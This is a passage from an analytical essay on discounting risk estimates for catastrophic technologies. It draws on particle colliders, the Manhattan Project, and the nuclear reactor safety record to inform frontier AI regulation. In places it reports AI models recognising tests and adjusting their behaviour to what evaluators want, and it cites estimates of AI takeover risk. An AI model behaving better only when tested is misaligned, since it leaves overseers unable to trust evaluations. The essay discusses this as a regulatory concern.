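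Correcting a risk estimate for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed matters most when the estimate is very small. In AI, the correction can matter even when the risk limit is much looser, because flaws are more likely and may be more dangerous. If a safety case has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, and a flawed case means a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the risk from flaws alone is 1 in 200, five times a limit of 1 in 1,000. A second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions would reduce that risk.

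### Strangelets and black holes

Physicists have had to make such an argument about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that smashes atomic nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes two physicists, Glashow and Wilson, who said that strangelets would first have to exist, form fairly stable lumps and carry a negative charge. RHIC would also have to be able to make them, which the two physicists thought "exceedingly unlikely".

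The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon and other bodies at higher energies than any collider produces without destroying them. In 1999 the physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used a version of this argument to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the 1999 argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3 percent, far higher than the estimated risk.

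In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the laboratory's argument that the Earth's survival showed such disasters were rare. People can observe only a planet that has survived, so they would see the same thing even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and the conclusion held, with the risk now put at no more than 1 in a trillion a year, which was lower than the earlier bound.

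*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* objects to how Dar and colleagues interpreted their bound. They wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Over that time, a risk of 2 in a billion a year adds up to a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva would create black holes that could swallow the Earth. In 2008, Giddings and Mangano responded with three arguments, each covering the case in which the one before it fails. First, several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't evaporate, they could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. Third, if they did lose it, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can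 still see.

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability, but Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that such a small number is much more likely to be wrong than to describe the danger accurately.

Ord and colleagues praised the three-part argument but didn't think it settled the matter. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw, P(X|not A), would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had argued that it was. The safety report should have included an estimate of this chance. Many physicists would no doubt call 0.15 percent absurdly high, since a mistake in a safety report doesn't create black holes, but that judgement is itself an estimate of P(X|not A).

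### Igniting the atmosphere

In an earlier case, from the Manhattan Project, both the risk and the limit were disputed. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell Arthur Compton, then his superior. Hans Bethe, who would lead the project's theoretical division, checked the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

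In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had set a limit on the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives the limit as three in a million, but Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower. Bethe denied there had been any such limit. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible.

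In a 1946 report for Los Alamos National Laboratory, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared how fast reacting nitrogen could produce energy with how fast the hot air would lose it as radiation. Where they were uncertain, they made the more dangerous assumption. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin narrowed at extreme temperatures that only far larger bombs could produce. They allowed a remote chance that a more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself, and called further work "highly desirable". Häggström takes this as evidence that the first test, in July 1945, went ahead before scientists had settled whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But the report is dated a year after the test, and Bethe insisted that the answer had been clear beforehand.

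In Ord and colleagues' terms, Bethe was claiming that P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, was zero. That leaves P(X|not A) × P(not A), which is zero only if the argument can't be wrong or if a flaw in it couldn't make catastrophe possible. If the chance of a flaw was 1 in 1,000, meeting Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would require P(X|not A) to be below 0.3 percent. This is quite plausible, because a mistake would have had to outweigh all the pessimistic assumptions. But weapons designers at Los Alamos did make a serious modelling error in 1954. They neglected the contribution of one form of lithium, so a hydrogen bomb test that they expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons yielded 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

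### When experts can give only a range

Suppose one expert puts the probability that a scaling step causes a catastrophe at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000, and the highest acceptable probability is 1 in 1,000. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about 1 in 200, which exceeds the limit. The geometric average, a common choice for quantities that differ by orders of magnitude, is 1 in 10,000, which is within it. A regulator who wants a single number should therefore choose the averaging rule before seeing the estimates.

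Some philosophers and statisticians would keep the range instead. They think people with thin evidence shouldn't claim one exact probability, because a set of probabilities describes their beliefs more accurately. These imprecise probabilities don't give each option a single expected value, so people need another rule for choosing. A cautious person judges each option by the worst figure in the range, while a bolder one gives some weight to both ends. The graded rule follows the cautious approach, since one credible estimate above *r* is enough to delay a step.

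A rule based on the highest credible estimate depends on which estimates count as credible. If the regulator always uses the highest estimate, a single expert who says 10 percent can block every scaling step. The regulator could require reasons for each estimate and discard those that a panel finds baseless, or could use a high percentile of the estimates instead of the highest.

The upper end of a range may also be wrong. Suppose reviewers conclude that a risk is no higher than 1 in 1,500, but there is a 1 percent chance that their reasoning is flawed and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds nearly 1 in 1,000 to the risk, which puts the total over the limit.

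*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probability estimates can still inform decisions, and gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to draw on. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people who face such a decision have to work with rough and contested probabilities.

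### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Other critics accept the estimates but doubt that very small probabilities should affect decisions. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless the victim hands over a wallet. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the victim decides by multiplying its probability by the number of deaths, the stranger can always make handing over the wallet look like the better choice by naming a larger number. These critics suspect that people who warn of extinction are relying on the same trick.

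*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers the Pascal's mugging objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is a good answer where the limit is 1 percent or 1 in 1,000, because people insure their homes against risks of that order and nobody considers that a case of Pascal's mugging. It doesn't help with limits of one in a million or less.

Ord and colleagues address the possible objection that their reasoning forbids even dropping a pencil, since doing so could conceivably destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of a plausible mechanism, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. The risk from strangelets, by contrast, deserved an investigation because physicists had described a mechanism for it. Their reply is less useful when there are mechanisms on both sides, such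 as when a new AI model might cause one catastrophe and prevent another.

Another option is to ignore any probability below some floor, but decision theorists have a standard argument against this. Given a 1 percent chance of a thousand deaths, halving the probability and multiplying the deaths by a thousand surely makes the risk worse, and so does doing it again. After 30 rounds the probability is about 1 in 100 billion, and the comparisons imply that this risk is the worst of all. Anyone who ignores it has to say at which round a thousandfold increase in deaths stopped outweighing a halved probability, and no round seems a better choice than the others.

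With a fixed *r*, the graded rule has a floor of this kind, so a mugger can't exploit it by naming larger numbers. But *r* has to depend on the size of the harm, and if it shrinks in proportion as the harm grows, the mugger can exploit the rule again.

A reasonable compromise is to lower the probability limit *r* as the harm grows, but only as far as evidence can show whether a developer has met it. Lottery operators can establish odds of 1 in 100 million because they know exactly how the draw works. A safety argument with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw can't establish a probability much below one in a million unless there is good reason to think that a flaw would be harmless, and arguments about frontier AI are much more likely to be flawed. If the harm calls for a lower limit than evidence can support, a regulator will learn more by asking whether anyone can describe a plausible route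 to the harm, and whether several independent arguments rule it out.

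## How experts disagreed about the risk of nuclear power

Engineers estimated the chance of a reactor meltdown before one had happened at any commercial plant of the usual water-cooled type. Reactors have since run long enough to test the estimate, which is rarely possible for such an unlikely event.

### A meltdown on paper

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a large reactor accident might cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Nobody had a good way to calculate how likely that was. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, relied on a poll of experts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The experts suggested a probability of about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that "no one knows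 now or will ever know" the exact figure.

Fifteen years later the AEC tried to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people for three years, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published their work as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400.

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after operators shut the reactor down, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. If cooling stops for long enough, the fuel melts and can release much of its radioactive material. Rasmussen's team used event trees to find out how that could happen. For example, if a large pipe carrying cooling water breaks, the tree branches on four questions: does the plant still have electric power, does the emergency cooling work, do the plant's systems remove radioactive material from the air inside the building, and does the building stay sealed? Four yes-or-no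 questions give 16 sequences, but only seven make physical sense, because nothing else works without power and the building will eventually fail once the core has melted.

Engineers then multiply the probabilities of the failures in each sequence. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the power then fails in 2 of every 1,000 breaks (both figures are invented), that sequence happens once in 5 million reactor-years.

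Few plants have ever lost all their power, so engineers calculate the figure of 2 in 1,000 with a fault tree. The safety systems need alternating current to drive the pumps and direct current to run the controls. Losing either disables them, so engineers add the two probabilities, and 1 in 1,000 for each gives 2 in 1,000. Alternating current can come from the outside grid or from the plant's diesel generators. Both have to fail before the plant loses it, so engineers multiply the two probabilities. If the grid fails one time in 50 and the diesels one time in 20, the plant loses alternating current one time in 1,000. Engineers continue down the tree until they reach pumps, valves and human errors for which there are records.

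But if half the events that bring down the grid also disable the diesels, the plant loses alternating current about one time in 100, ten times as often. Engineers call these common-cause failures. Rasmussen's team considered them the most uncertain part of the study and worked hard to find them.

### One in 20,000

The team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, so the chance of a meltdown at any of them would be 1 in 200 a year. Most meltdowns would probably kill nobody. The team put the chance that any of the 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in a million a year, and its summary compared this with the chance of a meteorite killing as many people. The team estimated that a fire would kill that many Americans once in 200 years and an earthquake once in 50.

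The meteorite comparison counted only people who would die soon after the accident. For an accident with a probability of 1 in a million per reactor-year, the same summary predicted up to 170 extra cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 deaths over 30 years. With 100 reactors, the chance of such an accident was 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the probability in the meteorite comparison. The team disclosed the later cancers and argued that doctors could hardly detect them among the many cancers people get anyway. But readers who remembered only the meteorite comparison got a much more comforting impression.

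The estimates also depended on some large assumptions. The team studied two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and used them to represent all 100, reasoning that newer plants would be safer. Many of the failure rates came from other industrial facilities, such as coal-fired power stations and chemical works. The team left out sabotage because it could not convincingly estimate its probability. It estimated that the accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction.

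### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

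The reviewers found some mistakes that understated the risk and others that overstated it. The team had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, and the reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the team claimed. But the team had also repeatedly chosen pessimistic values for uncertain quantities, as regulators do, and had given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency. Lewis repeated the verdict on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, and thought that Rasmussen agreed about the uncertainty.

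Other experts were more willing to say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The NRC's regulatory staff reviewed a 1974 draft and considered its accident probabilities generally too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the published estimate was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's reviewers, doubted that the method could show with much confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience. The largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which is decent evidence only against rates above about one per 100 reactor-years, 200 times Rasmussen's estimate.

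Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to compare different kinds of accidents. Rasmussen's team had traced much of the risk at one type of plant to a faulty arrangement of valves. The owners had since corrected it, which was worth doing whether the total risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

In 1975 the NRC praised the study as "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 it withdrew any endorsement of the study's summary and said it no longer considered the figure for overall risk reliable. The commission also supported wider use of the study's method in the same statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979).

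Ten weeks later, on 28 March, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material from escaping.

The accident embarrassed people who had called a meltdown practically impossible, but it also restored the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns, and Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous September that the NRC was paying too little attention to these causes. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history on the agency's blog, describes WASH-1400 as "rescued by a major reactor accident".

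### Counting meltdowns

The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, lists three significant accidents at power plants in more than 20,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The rate is about one per 6,700 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 if the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima are counted separately.

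Other counts are higher. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, used 3 to 5 events over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Rose and Sweeting got one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, put the rate of severe accidents as high as one per 1,400 reactor-years, depending on how one defines core damage. Counts that high include types of reactors that nobody operates commercially any more, such as Enrico Fermi Unit 1 near Detroit, where fuel melted in 1966.

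| Source | What it counts | Reactor-years per event |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 1975 | Predicted core melts | 20,000 |
| World Nuclear Association | Three accidents | about 6,700 |
| World Nuclear Association, with each Fukushima reactor separate | Five reactors | about 4,000 |
| Sornette and colleagues | Three to five core-damage events | 2,000 to 5,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Past core melts | 3,704 |
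| Cochran, in WISE International | Broader definition of core damage | as few as 1,400 |

Rasmussen's rate implies an average of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in that time is about 8 percent, so the record is evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it. One tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so treating them as independent accidents would wrongly make the prediction look far worse. Rasmussen's team also studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Reactors of the kind the team studied have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in the United States with one meltdown. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time is more than 20 percent.

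The core-melt estimate was therefore probably too low by a factor of three to five. That is roughly within the team's own error bounds, and respectable for a calculation made before the first meltdown.

Estimates of the damage were less accurate. Sornette and colleagues compared 99 accidents and incidents with WASH-1400's predictions, and found that engineers had underestimated the frequency of those costing over $1 billion by a factor of about 100. Part of the gap arises because WASH-1400 left out damage to the plant itself and the cost of replacing its electricity, while the database of real accidents includes property damage and lost production. However, Sornette and colleagues also found two to four large releases of radioactive material where typical assessments implied about 0.1, and differences in which costs were counted can't explain that. They warn that these numbers are too small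 to support broad conclusions.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, enlarged the database to 174 accidents. The rate of costly accidents had fallen since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, and the typical accident had become cheaper, but the worst accidents did more damage than before. In their model, an accident with ten times the damage is only about 3.5 times rarer, so a single disaster can do more damage than all the others combined. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 percent of the total damage. Decades of small accidents would therefore be a poor guide to the average loss.

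Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A later analysis of 216 events, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years. Neither figure is a reliable basis for planning, because only one accident has been that costly.

Specialists in reactor risk object that these comparisons misuse their work. An assessment usually covers one plant and often leaves out earthquakes, floods and other external events, so it was never meant to predict the world's accident rate. They also point out that engineers change reactors after every accident. Three Mile Island led to full control-room simulators for individual plants, and Fukushima led to designs that can cool the fuel for long periods without alternating-current power. These objections are fair, but nobody should present the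 result of an assessment that leaves out floods as the chance of a meltdown.

### Why the estimates went wrong

Fukushima combined several of the weaknesses that critics had described. The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the diesel generators. In the fault tree, both sources of alternating current have to fail, which looks unlikely unless a single event, such as an earthquake, can cause both failures. Assessments also usually modelled one reactor at a time and assumed that its surroundings were otherwise normal, but the crews at Fukushima had to deal with three meltdowns on a devastated coast. Engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not strengthened its defences, which were designed for less than 6 metres.

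People are even harder to model than floods. Operators made the accident worse at Three Mile Island, and at Chernobyl they disabled safety systems to carry out a test. But at Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, a worker's candle started a fire that burned through the cables of many safety systems, and operators improvised a way to keep the core cool. A model will exaggerate the risk if it includes only human mistakes, and understate it if it assumes operators follow their instructions. The Union of Concerned Scientists said later assessments assumed that workers make far fewer mistakes than they really do, that ageing does no damage, and that pressure vessels never fail.

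The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that better models would not solve the problem. A reactor's parts can interact in ways nobody expects, and a failure spreads too fast for people to work out what is happening. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from the design, and thought that extra safety devices could add more unexpected interactions. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power. His theory explains Three Mile Island well, but it gives no estimate of how often such accidents will happen. Meltdowns would be "normal" in Perrow's sense whether they happened once in 100 reactor-years or once in 100,000, yet a government might reasonably reject the first rate and accept the second.

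John Downer, another sociologist, attributes the difficulty to the limits of engineers' knowledge. Any calculation of risk rests on theories and tests that may be wrong in ways nobody can yet see. Airliners became extremely reliable because airlines fly huge numbers of similar planes and investigators learn from each crash. Engineers cannot learn about reactors in the same way, because there are too few reactors and society would not tolerate enough accidents.

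Downer also studied how experts defended their assessments after Fukushima, for example by saying that the failure was specific to Japan or that engineers had since corrected it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* reports similar reactions abroad to other accidents, such as "we don't build our reactors that way". This is sometimes true, as with Chernobyl, but experts who treat every accident as an exception will never count one as evidence against their estimates.

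Some analysts also had a reason to want a low estimate of the risk. The NRC's history says that some AEC officials wanted fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, and that WASH-1400's summary expressed more confidence than the calculations justified. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette has long argued that industry money and careers bias nuclear risk research towards optimism. Opponents of nuclear power have motives too, and several of the higher accident counts come from campaigners. A motive is a good reason to check a calculation, but it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. WASH-1400 was written for an agency that wanted reassurance, yet some of its errors exaggerated the risk.

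### Comparing worst cases

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Nuclear Power* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster proposed choosing between energy sources without using probabilities, because he thought nobody had any worth using. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz had shown that a rational choice made in complete ignorance of the probabilities can depend only on the best and worst outcome of each option. Elster argued that the options should be compared by their worst outcomes, as they are under maximin.

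This does not automatically rule out nuclear power. Its worst consequence might be a huge release of radioactive material near a city, or the spread of nuclear weapons, but the worst consequence of coal might be a climate catastrophe. Anyone who compares the worst outcome of one option with the usual outcome of the other will reject the first. Elster's premise has also weakened since 1979. We have learned a good deal from half a century of operating reactors about how often they melt down, though much less about how bad the worst meltdown or the worst warming could be.

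### The deaths from doing without

The case for nuclear power starts with the deaths that power plants cause in normal operation. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost all from air pollution, and that nuclear power causes fewer than 0.1. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so a coal plant that replaced it would kill about 200 people a year without any accident.

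Nuclear power is less deadly than coal per unit of electricity, even when disasters are counted. In 2006 Greenpeace estimated that Chernobyl would eventually cause about 93,000 cancer deaths, far more than most official estimates. The world's reactors generate about 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, so a disaster that deadly would have to happen about every 17 months for nuclear power to be as deadly as coal. Alexey Yablokov and colleagues attributed close to a million deaths to Chernobyl. By their estimate, a disaster like Chernobyl would have to happen about every 15 years.

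Closing reactors can therefore cause deaths. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, because fossil-fuel plants in Germany and abroad replaced much of the lost electricity. The estimate depends on what would have happened without the phase-out, and the yearly death toll falls as wind and solar power replace coal.

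Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found in 2019 that people then used less heating in cold weather. They estimated that this caused at least 1,280 additional deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, more than they expected the accident itself to cause. The evacuation around the plant contributed to about 2,000 more deaths, many of them among old people moved out of hospitals and care homes.

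The estimated death toll of a nuclear accident depends on how harmful very small doses of radiation are. Regulators generally use the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely safe. The usual figure is about a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert. If an accident gives 10 million people one thousandth of a sievert each, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year, the model predicts 500 deaths. There would be no deaths from this exposure if doses that small are harmless. Sornette and colleagues trace the worst predictions in older assessments, around 100,000 later deaths, to the linear model.

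In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine questioned the linear model, pointing out that cells can repair some damage, but a committee of the US National Academies supported it in 2006. A study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, published in 2023, found that cancer deaths rose with dose even at low doses. This is the strongest recent evidence for the model, but most of the workers received more than the tiny doses that would reach millions of people after an accident.

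### Which disagreements the evidence settled

The record now shows that commercial reactors can melt down, and that they have probably done so several times more often than Rasmussen's team predicted. It also shows that coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, even on pessimistic assumptions about radiation.

The dispute over risk assessment as a method is also largely over. The NRC now gives it a major role in regulation, mainly because it is good at finding weak points. The NRC's successor to WASH-1400, NUREG-1150, examined five plants. It reports that analysts and operators had discovered failures that WASH-1400 hardly recognised, such as leaking pump seals, and new ways to rescue a damaged reactor. It also advises caution about any core-damage estimate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

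Estimates for the newest plants are lower than that, and researchers can't check them against experience. If the world's 440 or so reactors each had a yearly meltdown risk of 1 in 100,000, people would wait more than 200 years on average for a single accident. By then engineers would have replaced all of them. Researchers can't check estimates of the harm from low-dose radiation against experience either, because 500 extra cancer deaths among 10 million people would be too few to detect among the roughly 2 million who will die of cancer anyway.

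Better data would not end the dispute over what to do. Someone who compares expected deaths will prefer nuclear power to coal, but someone who follows Elster and compares their worst cases may prefer coal, given the same facts.

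## What the nuclear dispute does and does not show about AI

Both sides of the argument about AI can find support in the history of nuclear power. People who distrust AI companies point out that engineers underestimated the chance of a meltdown, while people who distrust precaution point to the deaths from coal that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. Both points are true, but it's possible that both apply to frontier models or that neither does.

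### Discounting the developers' assurances

The overconfidence argument runs as follows:

1. Official estimates of rare nuclear accidents were overconfident.
2. This happened because analysts missed some routes to disaster, had little experience to check their figures against, and often worked for institutions that wanted a reassuring answer.
3. AI developers estimate the risks of their own models under similar conditions.
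4. Regulators should therefore trust developers' assurances less than the developers do.

Calling a risk estimate "overconfident" can mean that its error bounds are too narrow or that the estimate itself is too low. The nuclear record supports the first criticism better than the second. The Lewis review's only firm conclusion was that the error bounds were too narrow. The core-melt estimate was probably no more than three to five times too low, though estimates of the damage were further off.

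Evidence from outside the nuclear industry also supports the claim about institutional motives. According to the European Environment Agency, the leaded petrol industry had a virtual monopoly on research into its own product from 1925 until the 1970s, so regulators depended on its evidence. But the agency mostly studied products that turned out to be harmful, so its cases can't show how often companies are right when they say their products are safe.

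AI developers have a similar motive and know less about their product than reactor engineers did. However, some of the people closest to the companies say very alarming things. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano gave that figure as a private citizen. A company that wanted only to reassure people would not choose such a board member. Some critics reply that warning of enormous danger also advertises how powerful the technology is. If so, the companies' motives could push risk estimates up or down.

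We also can't tell from nuclear history how large the discount should be. Suppose a developer's "low" means 1 in 1,000. Correcting it by the error in the core-melt estimate gives about 1 in 250, while correcting it by the error in the frequency of billion-dollar accidents gives 1 in 10. We have no particular reason to think either factor applies to AI. The argument justifies a wider range around a developer's estimate, which can be enough to delay a step under the graded rule, but it doesn't show that the true risk is high.

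### The coal argument

The opposite argument has a longer chain of premises:

1. Nuclear power kills fewer people than the fuels that replaced it.
2. Fear of remote accidents stopped societies from building more of it.
3. Fear of frontier AI is also fear of a remote accident.
4. Whatever people use in place of a more capable model will do more harm than the model would.
5. Precaution about AI will therefore cost more than it saves.

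Nuclear power is safer than coal, though not clearly safer than wind or solar. Fear was only one of the things that held it back. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Supporters of nuclear power reply that regulation driven by fear caused much of the rise in costs, which is partly true. Fear played a much clearer part in Germany's phase-out after Fukushima.

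One unfortunate case doesn't show that precaution usually backfires. For the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms, in which critics said regulators had acted against a harmless product. They judged only four to be actual false alarms. In most of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not yet settled whether it was.

The clearest difference between the two cases is how likely the accident is. Christiano's 10 percent is 20 times the yearly chance that Rasmussen's team gave for a meltdown at any American reactor, and a takeover could kill most people. Christiano may be badly wrong, but the argument for that has to be about AI, not the safety of reactors.

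The premise about substitutes is also doubtful. When Germany closed a reactor, other power plants immediately had to replace its electricity, and researchers could estimate the deaths from their smoke. If a developer holds back a model, its customers keep using the previous one. They lose the benefits of the new model, which may be large, but the delay causes no harm comparable to the coal smoke unless a rival releases something more dangerous in its place.

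Nuclear power also saves enough lives in ordinary years to outweigh an occasional accident like Chernobyl, but several decades of benefits could not outweigh human extinction in the same way. The coal argument still shows that a regulator should compare a technology with its realistic substitutes before rejecting it.

### Reactors and models compared

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many are about weapons and treaties, and a newer group is about domestic safety regulation. Critics of the analogy stress how different the technologies are. Hatz replies that the differences can teach us something, such as that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of borrowing ideas about institutions, but probabilities are harder to borrow because each difference changes either the estimate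 or how far anyone should trust it.

| Feature | Reactors | Frontier models | Effect on a developer's risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Engineers can calculate how fast fuel heats up without cooling | Nobody can calculate which aims training will produce | Less reliable, in either direction |
| Catalogue of failures | Pumps, valves and power supplies with known failure rates | Open-ended uses, with many failures nobody has listed | Probably too low, since unlisted routes count as zero |
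| Accident record | Three major accidents in over 20,000 reactor-years | No catastrophe, only smaller incidents | Less reliable, and hard to correct |
| Upper bound on harm | Set by the radioactive material on site | Possibly everyone | No effect on the probability, but the limit must be much lower |
| Response to testing | None | A model may recognise a test and behave better | Probably too low |
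| Change between steps | One design runs for decades | A new model replaces the old one within months | Less reliable, because earlier results lose their value |
| Independent regulator | Can refuse a licence or close a plant | Developers judge most steps themselves, with some outside review | Probably too low |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas, and later wind and solar | The previous model, human labour or a rival's model | No effect on the probability, but a large one on the cost of refusing |

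The missing catalogue matters because a fault tree adds up only the routes to failure that somebody thought of. A language model can also fail in a way that hides the error, as Jackson and colleagues point out. For instance, it can give a wrong answer that looks right, which is much harder to notice than a burst pipe.

Rasmussen's team had to worry about whether its tests were relevant, but not about whether reactor equipment would behave differently because it was being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a lecture in which Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for.

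An independent regulator helps less than the table might suggest. Japan had nuclear regulators before Fukushima. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares reactor meltdowns with a takeover by misaligned AI. It cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance in practice encouraged the "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", so serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance. The paper concludes that AI rules should reward companies for engaging with new dangers, not just for completing set procedures.

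AI models are easier to test than nuclear reactors. Engineers could never melt down a thousand reactors to learn how they fail, but developers can run a model millions of times at little cost. This gives them good evidence about common faults, but much less about rare or concealed ones.

On balance, an AI developer's low risk estimate deserves less trust than Rasmussen's did. The differences between nuclear power and AI strengthen the overconfidence argument and weaken the coal argument, but they still don't yield a numerical estimate.

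### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

The closest precedent for a graded rule comes from biology. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, often the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, although the virus could make human cells in a dish cancerous. He dropped the plan in 1972 after microbiologists objected. In July 1974, he and other leading researchers called for a pause in the most dangerous experiments.

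In February 1975, 153 people met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether and how to resume the paused recombinant DNA experiments. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (M.J. Peterson, 2010) describes an intense debate. Some scientists feared that calling any experiment hazardous would make the pause permanent, while others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Berg later recalled that the debate shifted when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the safeguards to it.

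Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of containment:

- **Minimal risk:** laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, and prompt disinfection.
- **Low risk:** access for laboratory staff only, and safety cabinets for work that might create airborne droplets.
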